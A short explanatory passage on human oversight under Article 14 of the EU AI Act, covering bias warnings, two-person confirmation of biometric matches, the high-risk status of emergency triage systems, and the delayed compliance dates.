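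Warning people about an assistant's bias may not be enough, since it did not reduce the bias's influence in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to record their own view before they see the output. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but both know which match the system proposed.

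An assistant that only drafts surge plans would probably fall outside the high-risk category, but a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency falls within it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).
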